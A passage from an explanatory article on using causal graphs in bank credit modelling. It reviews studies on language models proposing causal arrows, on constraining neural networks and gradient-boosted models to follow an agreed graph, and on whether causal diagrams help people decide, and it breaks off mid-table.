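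Batool and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had been exposed to their datasets by asking it to list each dataset's variables from its name and the title of its paper. It listed all 11 in the protein data that many discovery studies use, but no more than four in any of the other five graphs, so they based their main conclusions on those five. This is a sensible precaution, but a model that can't list a graph's variables may still have been trained on text about the relations between them.

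A company's own data offer a stronger control. Casadei and colleagues used eight variables with in-house names from Amazon's delivery stations to explain how long a station stays at full capacity. Amazon's experts supplied the reference graph. A language model proposes a causal graph, software tests it against the data, and the model then revises the graph.

| Method | Differences from the experts' graph |
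|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 25 |
| LiNGAM | 22 |
| Nova Pro, first draft | 6 |
| Nova Pro, after revision | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first draft | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 6 |
| Nova Premier, first draft | 11 |
| Nova Premier, after revision | 17 |

The experts' graph has only about seven arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have scored roughly as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and far better than PC's. Only Nova Pro's result is good. Nova Premier's graph got worse as it was revised to fit the test results, yet the model reported 100% confidence in the final version, while Nova Pro reported 80% in its own. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking matters less now than the finding that a model's stated confidence can be badly wrong.

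Renaming the variables X₁, X₂ and so on would stop a language model from recalling the graph, but also from using the knowledge that makes it useful. Li and Russo instead kept real names and created new graphs, generating them at random and matching each to a set of concepts in CauseNet, a large collection of cause-and-effect claims extracted from web pages. A model's training data may include each claim, but is unlikely to include the whole graph. Training on web text still gives the model an advantage, because the "true" arrows are taken from claims on web pages.

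### Combining a model's answers with independence tests

Li and Russo's method treats causal discovery as an argument between claims that can't all be true. It works in four steps:

1. A variant of the PC algorithm tests which variables are independent and ranks the results by credibility.
2. The language model, which never sees the data, supplies its unanimous lists of required and forbidden directions.
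3. The software keeps a required direction only if the tests left a line between the two variables. The model can therefore orient a line but not add one.
4. The software looks for a graph that fits everything. If there is none, it drops the least credible test result and tries again.

Test results from the lender's sample of 200 borrowers conflict in this way. Income and default test as independent, both on their own and given utilisation, yet both are linked to utilisation, and no graph implies all of these results. If the language model rules out an arrow from default to utilisation, the software has to drop test results until the faulty one is gone. If the language model also requires an arrow from income to utilisation, the software returns income → utilisation → default.

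The method can go wrong in the same way. If the model unanimously required arrows from both income and default to utilisation, the software would throw out the correct test result and keep the faulty one. In the current version, the model's answers are fixed constraints unless a missing line blocks them, although Li and Russo describe them as open to challenge by the data. They leave weighting the answers to future work.

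They tested the method on 54 new graphs with 5,000 cases each, mainly using gemini-2.5-flash, a small model from 2025. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Variables | PC variant | PC variant with model's answers | Argumentation | Argumentation with model's answers | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
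| 15 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The model's answers improved accuracy at every graph size, though much less on the larger graphs. The argumentation step is harder to justify on accuracy. With 15 variables, it scored slightly lower than entering the same answers directly into the PC variant, and when Li and Russo raised the tests' significance threshold from 1% to 5%, it scored lower at all three sizes. However, argumentation also lists the test results that the software rejected, which a bank might value more than a small gain in F1.

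The model's unanimous answers were not always accurate. On average, about 88% of the arrows it unanimously forbade were absent from the true graph, but only about half of those it required were present. (These averages count graphs for which it listed nothing as zero.) The prompt partly explains this, because it tells the model to consider both direct and indirect effects. Like the officer who truthfully says that income affects default, the model may be right that one variable affects another but wrong that the effect is direct. The third step is a good defence against this error because, if the tests have correctly found a line between two variables, knowing that one affects the other by any route is enough to orient the line.

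The variable descriptions are a weakness of the experiment. Another language model wrote them after seeing the true graph, with instructions not to reveal the arrows. Li and Russo call this an upper bound on the information a real user would have. Where the model's answers were poor and the test results good, adding answers based on the descriptions lowered F1 by 0.12 on average. With variable names alone, the worst average loss was 0.01.

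### A language model as referee

*Causal Ensemble Agent* gives the language model a smaller role. The software runs six discovery algorithms on many resamples of the data, records the share of resamples in which each algorithm finds a given link, and averages those shares. It uses GPT-5.5 only when the average is close to the cut-off. GPT-5.5 then receives information about the variables, the dataset and the algorithms, and scores each algorithm from 0 to 10. The software recalculates the average using those scores as weights.

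Suppose the cut-off for keeping a link is 50%, and three algorithms find a link between divorce and default in 90% of resamples while the other three find it in 14%. The plain average is 52%, so the link stays. If GPT-5.5 gives the first three algorithms a score of 8 and the other three a score of 2, the weighted average is 75%. With the scores reversed, it is 29% and the link is dropped. The model can't add a link that no algorithm found, but its scores determine whether a link stays when the plain average is close to the cut-off.

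The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Best single algorithm | Equal weights | Weights from GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 asked for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Asia | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Child | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Insurance | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
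| Alzheimer's | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Arctic sea ice | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Sangiovese (grapes) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The weights GPT-5.5 assigned to the algorithms beat equal weights on all eight datasets. They also beat the best single algorithm on six, which is impressive because a user wouldn't know in advance which algorithm would be best.

The researchers argue that a model acting as a referee has less opportunity to use a memorised graph than one that draws arrows. The referee could still use one, because the prompt contains the variables' names and shows which algorithms support the link. A model that has memorised the Asia graph could favour the algorithms that agree with it. When the researchers removed the names and the other background information, the advantage over equal weights disappeared. Either real knowledge of the subject or a memorised graph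 would produce that result, and running the method on Li and Russo's new graphs would help to tell them apart.

### Whether a model should ever supply an arrow

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) would rule out all of these designs. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, they argue that an agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software, may summarise data, explain methods, run the algorithm the user chose and help interpret the result, but should never supply arrows, directions, priors or constraints.

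Their main concern is that once a language model's answers have been used in the search, nobody can tell from the finished graph whether an arrow from income to utilisation reflects the loan data, a common belief in the training text or the wording of the prompt. They apply the rule to small decisions too, such as dropping a variable or using a hint about dates to sort variables into tiers.

Wu and colleagues would let a language model guide the search for a graph but not decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. Guess2Graph, which its designers also tried with language models, stays within that limit. *Causal Ensemble Agent* goes somewhat beyond it, because its weights can decide a close case and GPT-5.5 also picks a direction for any line the algorithms leave undirected.

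Zheng and colleagues illustrate their rule with a personality questionnaire, but they report no experiment in which it leads to better graphs or better decisions. Li and Russo measured an improvement from breaking the rule, but their result is an average over random graphs. A bank has to explain particular arrows to a regulator, such as the one from income to utilisation, and evidence that the model is usually helpful is a poor explanation for any one of them.

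Much of what a credit officer knows comes from text, so it would be unfair to dismiss a model's answer just because it does too. But the officer can also say which customers a belief is based on, and a colleague can question it. Zheng and colleagues let a domain expert adopt an agent's suggestion as an explicit assumption, and the value of this step depends largely on how the expert checks the suggestion. An officer who approves forty suggested arrows in ten minutes has signed off on them without adding any evidence. causaLens' workflow makes this kind of approval easy, because its language model proposes directions before the experts review the graph.

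A language model is most useful to a bank when it points to evidence that people can check. If it finds a line in the data dictionary showing that the bank records income at application, the bank can cite the dictionary as the basis for the constraint, regardless of who found the line. If the model can offer only a plausible explanation, the bank should ask the officer the same question, and the officer should answer before seeing the model's answer.

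### What a bank would have to record

A bank that lets a language model contribute to its graph still has to be able to explain who put each arrow there and why. For a single answer, that would take a record along these lines:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, settings, date and time |
| Prompt | The full text, including descriptions and documents |
| Answers | All five runs, including what the unanimity rule discarded |
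| Use | Entered as a fixed constraint, I→U; one test result dropped to fit it |
| Acceptance | Name of the credit officer, the date, and the reason: income is on the application form, which predates the card |
| Effect | Without the answer, the line between income and utilisation has no direction |

Casadei and colleagues' published log includes the first two items and the model's reply, but does not record who accepted the reply. Zheng and colleagues want the agent's recommendations, the user's decisions and the algorithm's output recorded separately, which would supply the missing information.

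Keeping every run matters because the answers can vary widely from one run to the next. In one of Casadei and colleagues' tests, 20 runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 20 different graphs from the second round of revision onwards. A team could rerun the prompt until it liked the result, and a log of only the last run would not show this. The bank may also be unable to repeat the runs later, because providers withdraw old models.

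The last item in the table requires running the discovery algorithm a second time without the language model's answers. Any arrow that appears, disappears or changes direction between the two runs depends on the language model, and a validator should ask for the evidence behind those arrows first.

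## Making a predictive model follow the agreed graph

A bank that has agreed on a causal graph and recorded the reason for each arrow still has to train a model to predict default. Ordinary training optimizes for accurate predictions and does not use the graph. To make the model follow the graph, the bank has to restrict the model's inputs, its internal weights or the direction in which inputs affect the prediction. Some of these restrictions barely reduce accuracy, while others reduce it a lot.

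### How the two graphs come apart

The agreed graph describes borrowers, while the model's own graph describes software. Every input the model uses is a cause of its prediction, because changing the input changes the output. *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) points out that this is true even of inputs that are effects of the real outcome. A debt collector's letter doesn't cause a default, but it does cause a model that uses such letters to predict a higher risk.

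Even when the experts are right, rough monthly readings of utilisation can lead a model to use income directly. Suppose the true graph is I→U→D and the readings put 10% of borrowers in the wrong utilisation group. The lender's original table then turns into this one:

| Recorded group | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high utilisation | 290 | 55 | 19% |
| High income, high utilisation | 130 | 20 | 15% |
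| Low income, low utilisation | 210 | 15 | 7% |
| High income, low utilisation | 370 | 20 | 5% |

Among borrowers with the same recorded utilisation, those on low incomes now default more often, because more of them actually have high utilisation. Using income therefore improves the model's predictions, even though the agreed graph still describes borrowers correctly.

Some tools draw a graph of a finished model without changing it. In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) train a second model to imitate the first one's scores and express them as a causal graph of concepts that people understand. They tested it on bird photographs and an online retailer's fraud data. They kept the second model separate so that the original would lose no accuracy, but this also means that a fraud analyst who deletes an arrow from the explanation doesn't change the original model's decisions.

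### Cutting arrows inside a neural network

Russo and Toni (2022), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, let experts edit the model itself. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, called neurons, and multiplies them by adjustable weights along the way. For the lender's three variables, the method works like this:

1. **Train one sub-network per variable.** One sub-network predicts default from income and utilisation, another reconstructs income from utilisation and default, and the third reconstructs utilisation from the other two. They share their middle layers, but each has its own input weights. Training penalises errors, loops and unnecessary weights. The penalty for loops is the one from NOTEARS.
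2. **Read a graph from the input weights.** The strength of the arrow from variable i to variable k is w(i,k) = √(Σ θ²), summed over the weights θ that connect i to the first layer of neurons in k's sub-network. If income feeds two neurons in the default sub-network with weights of 0.3 and −0.4, the strength of I→D is 0.5. The software draws this arrow if it is stronger than D→I and exceeds a threshold.
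3. **Show the graph to experts.** They can delete arrows, or change the threshold to remove more or fewer of the weak ones.
4. **Set the weights of deleted arrows to zero and retrain.** The weights stay at zero while the others adjust.
5. **Repeat** until the experts have nothing left to change.

If the credit officer deletes I→D, income no longer enters the default sub-network, so two applicants with the same recorded utilisation are guaranteed to get the same predicted risk whatever they earn. But the officer can't require the model to use an arrow. An approved arrow may end up with a weight close to zero, or with an effect in the opposite direction from what the officer expects.

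### Where the accuracy gain came from

Russo and Toni's most striking result comes from Adult Income, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A lender could use such a model to check whether applicants can afford a loan. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

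| Training records | No restrictions (210 arrows) | Prior knowledge only (116) | Automatic pruning (46) | Automatic pruning, then human edits (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20,000 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With 20,000 records, pruning the graph from 210 arrows to 30 raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.86. The software did just as well without human knowledge by trying a range of thresholds and keeping the one that gave the best predictions. Human edits to the resulting graph changed none of the scores, and human knowledge without the pruning raised the AUC by only 0.01.

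The human knowledge could hardly have made a difference, because it removed no arrows into income. The assumptions made in advance ruled out 94 arrows: those into race, sex, age and native country, those out of income, and some between other variables. Later edits removed 16 more, into variables such as sex and age. The sub-network that predicts income therefore kept all its inputs, and the deletions could affect its predictions only through the middle layers it shares with the other sub-networks. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if experts deleted an input that the model relies on, which is the case a bank would worry about.

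The comparison also overstates the method's advantage in two ways. The 210 figure counts both directions for each of the 105 pairs of variables, so the software removes half of the arrows just by picking one direction per pair. The unrestricted network barely improved between 1,000 and 20,000 records, which suggests that it was a weak baseline.

The pruned network's accuracy is also not evidence that its graph is right, because the network scored 0.86 even before the human edits, when the graph had arrows from income to sex and age.

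The results on credit data are less dramatic and probably more useful to a bank. On data that the credit-scoring company FICO released about applicants for home equity loans, automatic pruning kept 85 of 552 arrows, or about 15% of the weights in the first layer, and lowered the AUC by at most 0.01. A model with so few connections is easier to check. But on Californian house prices, pruning raised the mean squared error from 0.66 to 1.02 when the network had all the data. Russo and Toni's summary doesn't reflect this increase, since it puts the worst loss at 1%.

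No domain experts took part in these tests. Russo and Toni supplied the common-sense assumptions about the census data themselves, and they leave studies with experts to future work.

### Training a network to match expected effects

Experts often know more about an effect than whether it exists. They may know that it is positive, that it levels off, or that it is U-shaped, as the effect of blood pressure on health can be. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, use this knowledge during training. Their method, CREDO, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

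prediction error + λ × average of max(0, |model's slope − expected slope| − ε).

The slope is how fast the prediction changes with one input while the others stay the same, and the average is over the training cases. Suppose that for one case the expert expects a slope of 0.5, the network's slope is −0.2, and the permitted margin ε is 0.1. The penalty for that case is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The expert sets the expected slope to zero if an input should have no effect. The number λ determines how much the expert's expectations count relative to accuracy. An expert who knows only the general shape of the curve can let the software pick the exact version that predicts best on held-out data.

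The formula above is for direct effects. CREDO can also match total effects, which include effects that pass through other variables, but this requires knowing which variables lie in between and how they respond. The credit officer's statement that higher income reduces default is true, but it describes a total effect in I→U→D. A data scientist who enters it as a direct effect will train the network to give income a direct effect on default, which the agreed graph rules out.

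Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on twelve datasets, including these:

| Prediction | Expected direct effects | Accuracy without CREDO | Accuracy with CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | None for race | 67.9% | 67.1% |
| Above-average mileage of cars | Negative for weight, horsepower and engine size | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Above-average house prices in Boston | Positive for rooms, negative for crime and pollution | 88.2% | 85.3% |

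The losses are small, though almost three points on house prices might matter to a lender. A penalty also constrains the model less than fixing a weight at zero. In the reoffending model, the measured departure from zero effect for African American defendants fell from 0.055 to 0.016 but didn't disappear. A bank that needs an input to have no influence, for instance because a rule prohibits it, should remove the input or its weights.

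CREDO made the car model more robust to large errors in its inputs. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to the test data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 68.4% and CREDO's to 79.7%. With only a little noise, the ordinary network was slightly better. All of this assumes the expert is right, which Kancheti and colleagues state but don't test.

### Fixing the direction of an effect

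Many lenders use gradient boosting rather than neural networks. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The common software packages accept monotonic constraints, which are rules that a prediction may only rise, or only fall, as an input increases. If a credit officer says that more missed payments never make a borrower safer, the software rejects any branch in a tree that would imply otherwise, so the rule holds for every applicant, which CREDO's penalty doesn't guarantee.

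Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured what such rules cost on five public datasets, using three popular packages. The price is the percentage of AUC lost:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

Koklev then reversed all the constraints, so that, for example, a better credit score could only raise the predicted risk.

| Dataset | Records | Constrained inputs | Price, right directions | Price, wrong directions |
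|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,500 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 1.05 million | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

(The prices for right directions are averages over the three packages. Those for wrong directions come from one package, XGBoost.)

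Correct constraints seem to reduce predictive performance very little for a large consumer lender, but the Polish data suggest that the loss may be larger for smaller portfolios with many constraints. AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers. On the Polish data, the constraints also worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, by about 13%. A bank that uses the predicted probabilities to set interest rates or capital reserves would care more about this error than about the ranking.

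Koklev chose the directions from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked them against the training data, and left doubtful inputs, such as age, unconstrained. This is good practice, and it keeps the measured loss in predictive performance small. Constraints based on an officer's untested opinions could reduce performance more.

The last column offers an easy way to catch mistakes, since a constraint that greatly reduces accuracy deserves a second look. The officer may still be right, though. Suppose a bank approves people with short job histories only if everything else about them is excellent, including things the dataset doesn't record. Among approved borrowers, short job histories may then go with fewer defaults. A rule that a shorter job history never lowers the predicted risk would reduce accuracy on the bank's existing loans, although it may be correct for new applicants. Kancheti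 and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network trained on keen runners learns that eating more goes with a lower body mass index and then makes wrong predictions for people who don't run.

A low price doesn't prove much either. Koklev reversed every constraint at once, and a single wrong one among many could easily go unnoticed.

### Readable models built along the graph

The simplest way to make a model follow the agreed graph is to give it only the direct causes of the outcome as inputs. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, does this for every variable in the graph that has causes, using two types of model that people can read. Generalised additive models add up a separate curve for each input, so a reader can look at each curve on its own. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that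 fits the data.

Having a model for each variable makes it possible to ask what would happen if the bank changed something. Suppose I→U→D is true, the bank measures utilisation perfectly, and someone asks what the default rate would be if every borrower had a high income. A single model that predicts default from both inputs would change everyone's income, leave utilisation as it was, and answer 11%, the same as now. Models built along the graph would first work out that only 20% of borrowers would then have high utilisation, and would predict

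0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%,

which is correct.

Zapata Gonzalez simulated a factory in which batch size affects both energy use and the number of workers, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. The table shows total error as a percentage of total energy use, first on ordinary predictions and then when every batch has 300 units.

| Type of model | Ordinary, all inputs | Ordinary, along the graph | What-if, all inputs | What-if, along the graph |
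|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.7% | 0.1% | 42.4% | 0.3% |
| Additive model | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| XGBoost | 3.4% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Linear regression | 0.7% | 9.5% | 41.5% | 6.2% |

The models given all inputs relied heavily on the number of workers, which predicts energy use well until someone changes the batch size. Symbolic regression with all inputs produced a readable formula, but it contained the wrong variables. Linear regression did much worse on ordinary predictions when it followed the graph, probably because the number of workers had compensated for a curved effect that a straight line can't capture. A bank that restricts a model to direct causes should therefore check that the model is flexible enough to capture their effects.

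On four published simulated datasets, following the graph made ordinary predictions less than one percentage point worse for most types of model and again helped with what-if questions. But typical what-if errors were still 104% to 109% for models that followed the graph, compared with 112% to 116% for models that used all inputs. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 100%, so none of the models was much use for these questions.

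Zapata Gonzalez gave the models the true graph in every test and acknowledges that a wrong graph could make the what-if answers in particular unreliable. The lender would have that problem if it built its models on the graph I←U←D.

### When following the graph costs accuracy

Advocates of causal models often argue that direct causes keep predicting an outcome when conditions change, while mere correlations break down. This can happen with the lender's misrecorded utilisation. Suppose one model uses recorded utilisation and income, and another follows the agreed graph and uses only recorded utilisation. The lender then expands into a market where 40% of borrowers have high utilisation, as before, but income and utilisation are unrelated.

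| Recorded group | Model with income | Model without income | True rate, old market | True rate, new market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high utilisation | 19% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| High income, high utilisation | 15% | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| Low income, low utilisation | 7% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| High income, low utilisation | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

The model with income is exactly right in the old market, and the model without it is exactly right in the new one. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) also found in an experiment that the non-causal model had smaller errors than the causal model on familiar data, but larger ones once the correlations among the inputs changed. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) adds that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the same data, can't reveal this weakness. In the old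 market, it would always select the model with income.

Tests on real data have given the argument less support. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and social benefits. For each task, they sorted the inputs by whether research supports a causal effect on the outcome, trained models on one population and tested them on another. Allowing for sampling error, models with every available input were the most accurate in both populations on all 16 tasks. In the five tasks with inputs that are clearly effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes, adding these to the causal inputs improved predictions for the new population.

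Part of the reason is that the strictly causal sets were small. The set for predicting income contained 4 of 23 inputs, and in seven of the tasks, models restricted to strictly causal inputs mostly predicted the more common outcome. But a broader set that included every plausible cause didn't beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt accept the theoretical result that a model built on direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when the inputs can change by any amount. But they doubt that data like theirs often meet its assumptions, which are that the data include all direct causes and that the effect of these causes on the outcome stays the same.

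Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at three of the tasks where causal inputs did worst. Many of the inputs labelled causal were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between populations, while many of the others hardly changed. In such data, dropping the non-causal inputs throws away reliable information. They also simulated an outcome

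y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input and r stands for the others. The model with all inputs won when s was 1 in both training and test data. The model with only x won when s changed from 1 in training to −1 in the test, which reverses the relation between r and the outcome. A reversal is a drastic change, and a milder one might not have been enough. (The simulation computes y from r, so strictly speaking r is a cause whose effect changes, but the lesson about unstable relations is the same.)

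*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the success of non-causal inputs to unrecorded causes. If illness leads to default and the bank has no record of it, pharmacy spending can improve predictions by standing in for the illness, even though the spending doesn't cause default. Income stands in for true utilisation in the same way. The best stand-ins may be ones the bank isn't allowed to use, such as health data under the EU's consumer credit directive. An unrecorded cause can also undermine the model that follows the graph. If high utilisation became more common in the new market, the default rate among borrowers recorded as having it would rise above 18%, because a smaller share of them would be recorded that way by mistake, and the model without income would be wrong too.

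So a bank can't assume that following the graph will protect it, and should say which change it expects protection from. If it plans to enter a new market or change credit limits, it can test both models on data from another region or from later years. Koklev did this with Lending Club loans, training on those from 2007 to 2015 and testing on those from 2017 and 2018. The constraints made no noticeable difference.

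Training the unrestricted model is worthwhile even if the bank never intends to use it. If it predicts much better than the model that follows the graph, the graph is missing an arrow, the data are missing a cause, or the bank has measured something badly. In the lender's case, the gap between 19% and 15% would be a reason to check the monthly utilisation readings. If daily readings put every borrower in the right group, income would not improve the predictions, and the bank could follow the agreed graph without losing accuracy.

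## Do causal graphs help people understand and decide?

The people who have to use or approve a model may not benefit from seeing the agreed causal graph, even if the model follows it exactly. causaLens predicts that experts who help build a graph will come to trust the model. Trust is one of four things a graph might improve, and the four don't always improve together.

| Outcome | What a researcher might ask a credit officer |
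|---|---|
| Liking the graph | Is it clear and useful? |
| Trusting the model | Would you rely on its predictions? |
| Predicting the model | What risk will it give this applicant? |
| Deciding better | Which of these borrowers should the bank call first? |

Researchers can measure liking and trust with a questionnaire, but they need tasks with known answers to measure the other two. A bank officer who trusts a model but cannot predict what it will do is unlikely to notice when it goes wrong.

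### Everyday decisions with a ready-made graph

The largest experiments measured people's decisions. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people online how a student could avoid gaining weight in her first year at college. A third saw only the question, a third also read a short text about what affects body weight, and the rest saw the same information as a diagram with arrows. The researchers counted a healthy diet as the correct answer because it was the most direct cause of weight.

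| Answer | No information | Causal text | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a healthy diet (correct) | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Walk for 30 minutes every weekend | 9.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Avoid hanging out with friends | 0.9% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Watch less TV | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Both the text and the diagram made people's choices worse, and the differences are too large to be explained by chance. Most of the drop in correct answers was matched by a rise in people choosing the weekend walk. This is plausibly because the diagram showed physical activity as a cause of weight, and some people chose the option that mentioned it without noticing that one walk a week was less than the amount recommended in the diagram. The diagram also showed friends as an indirect cause of weight, which may be why more people told Jane to avoid her friends.

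People who said the diagram had helped them were no more likely to answer correctly than people who said it hadn't. Of those who said it had helped, 80.7% answered correctly, compared with 86.5% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the diagram interfered with what people already believed about weight. They therefore asked a different group about managing type 2 diabetes, which most people have never had to do. Among participants without the disease, a simple diagram raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.6%, and a repeat with new participants found a similar gain. Among participants with the disease, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but this group had only 23 people. Eight of 13 answered correctly without the diagram, and five of ten did with it.

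In another experiment, with a different diabetes question, people with the disease again did worse when given causal information. All seven who answered without it were right, compared with five of the 12 who saw it as text or a diagram. This time, people without diabetes didn't benefit overall. On a question about making retirement savings safer, causal information reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, and it did so whether or not people had ever made choices about a retirement plan, so personal experience can't be the whole explanation. People may also have firm views on money and weight without any special experience of managing them.

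The participants could read the diagrams well enough to be right 81% of the time on made-up problems, such as which switches speed up a conveyor belt. In a Columbia University dissertation, Mason similarly found that people who had diagrams with abstract labels did better at most tasks, such as tracing causal paths, than people who had text or diagrams with real-world labels. People seem to have trouble when they have to combine a graph with what they already know.

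Causal diagrams also changed people's confidence. On the weight question, the share who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5%. On the diabetes question, among people without the disease, it rose from 41.7% to 68.8%. In both cases, confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy.

### Small graphs fitted to the question

Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested whether people struggle because a graph contains more information than the decision requires. They extracted small diagrams from large ones, keeping only the causal paths relevant to each question.

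| Experiment | No diagram | Small diagram | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, 263 people | 68.3% | 84.1% | 68.1% |
| Twelve everyday topics, 300 people | 59.0% | 72.5% | 60.4% |
| The same topics, 400 other people | 54.0% | 74.6% | 58.6% |

The small diagrams helped every time, but the full ones made no significant difference. In the last experiment, some participants saw the small diagram with just two more variables, and their accuracy was only 63.3%. The extra variables should have made the question easier, because they often ruled out one of the wrong answers.

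The full diagrams for the twelve topics did not help people in this study, which counts against showing an executive the whole agreed graph. Those diagrams each had 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows. The hand-drawn graphs that Tennant and colleagues examined had about as many variables but 29 arrows on average, so many finished graphs are more complicated than the ones tested here.

A bank can keep the full graph and highlight the relevant routes. When Kleinberg and Marsh coloured those routes orange in the full diagrams for the twelve topics, accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 65.1% for the same diagrams without colour.

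But the small diagrams contained only the routes that led to the correct answer, so whoever drew them already knew the answer. Some of the gain may have come from pointing people towards it. A bank that is still deciding whether to lower utilisation can't honestly show its executives only the arrow from utilisation to default, because it would more or less be telling them what to decide.

In one question, a small diagram strongly affected which action people chose. The question concerned a chain in which seeing food advertisements affects diet, and diet affects weight. Without a diagram, 96% of participants chose to change the diet and 1% to avoid the advertisements. With a diagram showing only this chain, 55% chose the diet and 44% the advertisements. Kleinberg and Marsh don't count either answer as wrong, although changing the diet, the direct cause, is more likely to work when each step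 is uncertain. Similarly, an executive who sees only income → utilisation → default may start thinking about customers' incomes, which the bank can do little about.

In a final experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted before each question. They asked for the small diagram 42% of the time and the full one 14%. Accuracy was 80.2% with the small diagram, 69.7% with the full one and 64.6% when people declined any diagram. These figures are harder to interpret than the earlier ones because people who ask for a small diagram may differ from those who don't. Participants who felt more confident about the topics did slightly worse, which is a reason for a bank not to rely on its executives to know when they need the graph.

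### When a graph partly matches people's beliefs

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) looked at what people were thinking when they got such questions wrong. They gave 337 people four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes, and asked them to explain each answer. Accuracy was 61.6% with no information, 53.5% with causal text and 50.1% with a diagram.

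Participants' explanations included many ideas that were in neither the question nor the diagram. One participant preferred exercise because a healthy diet takes effort every day, while another thought a healthy diet was one of the easier options. A third assumed that owning many kinds of investment would be riskier because they would be harder to track. The diagrams had no arrows showing how easy something is to do.

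The participants who saw text or diagrams also described how the information compared with their own beliefs. Among those who saw text, accuracy was lower for people who reported a partial match and higher for people who reported no match. Neither pattern was statistically significant among those who saw diagrams, but people who said they had relied entirely on the diagram did better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people cope when they can either follow the information or ignore it, and struggle when they try to reconcile it with their beliefs. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the study was exploratory, didn't check whether people's beliefs were correct, and didn't assign anyone to a partial match at random.

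If it is right, experts who negotiate a graph might find it harder to use than a newcomer would, because a graph that comes out of votes and compromises probably matches each participant's beliefs only in part. But these experts have heard the reasons for each arrow, which the people in these experiments had not.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to a bank. In all three papers, the participants were lay people making everyday choices with graphs they had only just seen and had not helped to build. A credit officer would use the same graph many times and could ask colleagues about it. Personal experience is also different from expertise. In the experiment on retirement savings and diabetes, people's ratings of their own knowledge were almost unrelated to their scores on a test of it. Most importantly, the graphs described health and money rather than a predictive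 model, so the experiments don't show whether a graph helps people predict what a model will do.

### Exploring a model through its graph

Hoque and Mueller (2021) came closer to testing this with *Outcome-Explorer*, a tool that lets users set the value of any variable in a causal graph and watch the prediction change. If a user of such a tool fixed utilisation in the graph income → utilisation → default, the arrow from income to utilisation would fade, because changing income would no longer affect the predicted risk.

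Eighteen people without training in machine learning used a simplified version of the tool and SHAP, a popular method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Both displays explained the same causal model. Participants had to reach a target, such as lowering a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few and as small changes to the inputs as possible.

| Average result | SHAP | Causal graph |
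|---|---|---|
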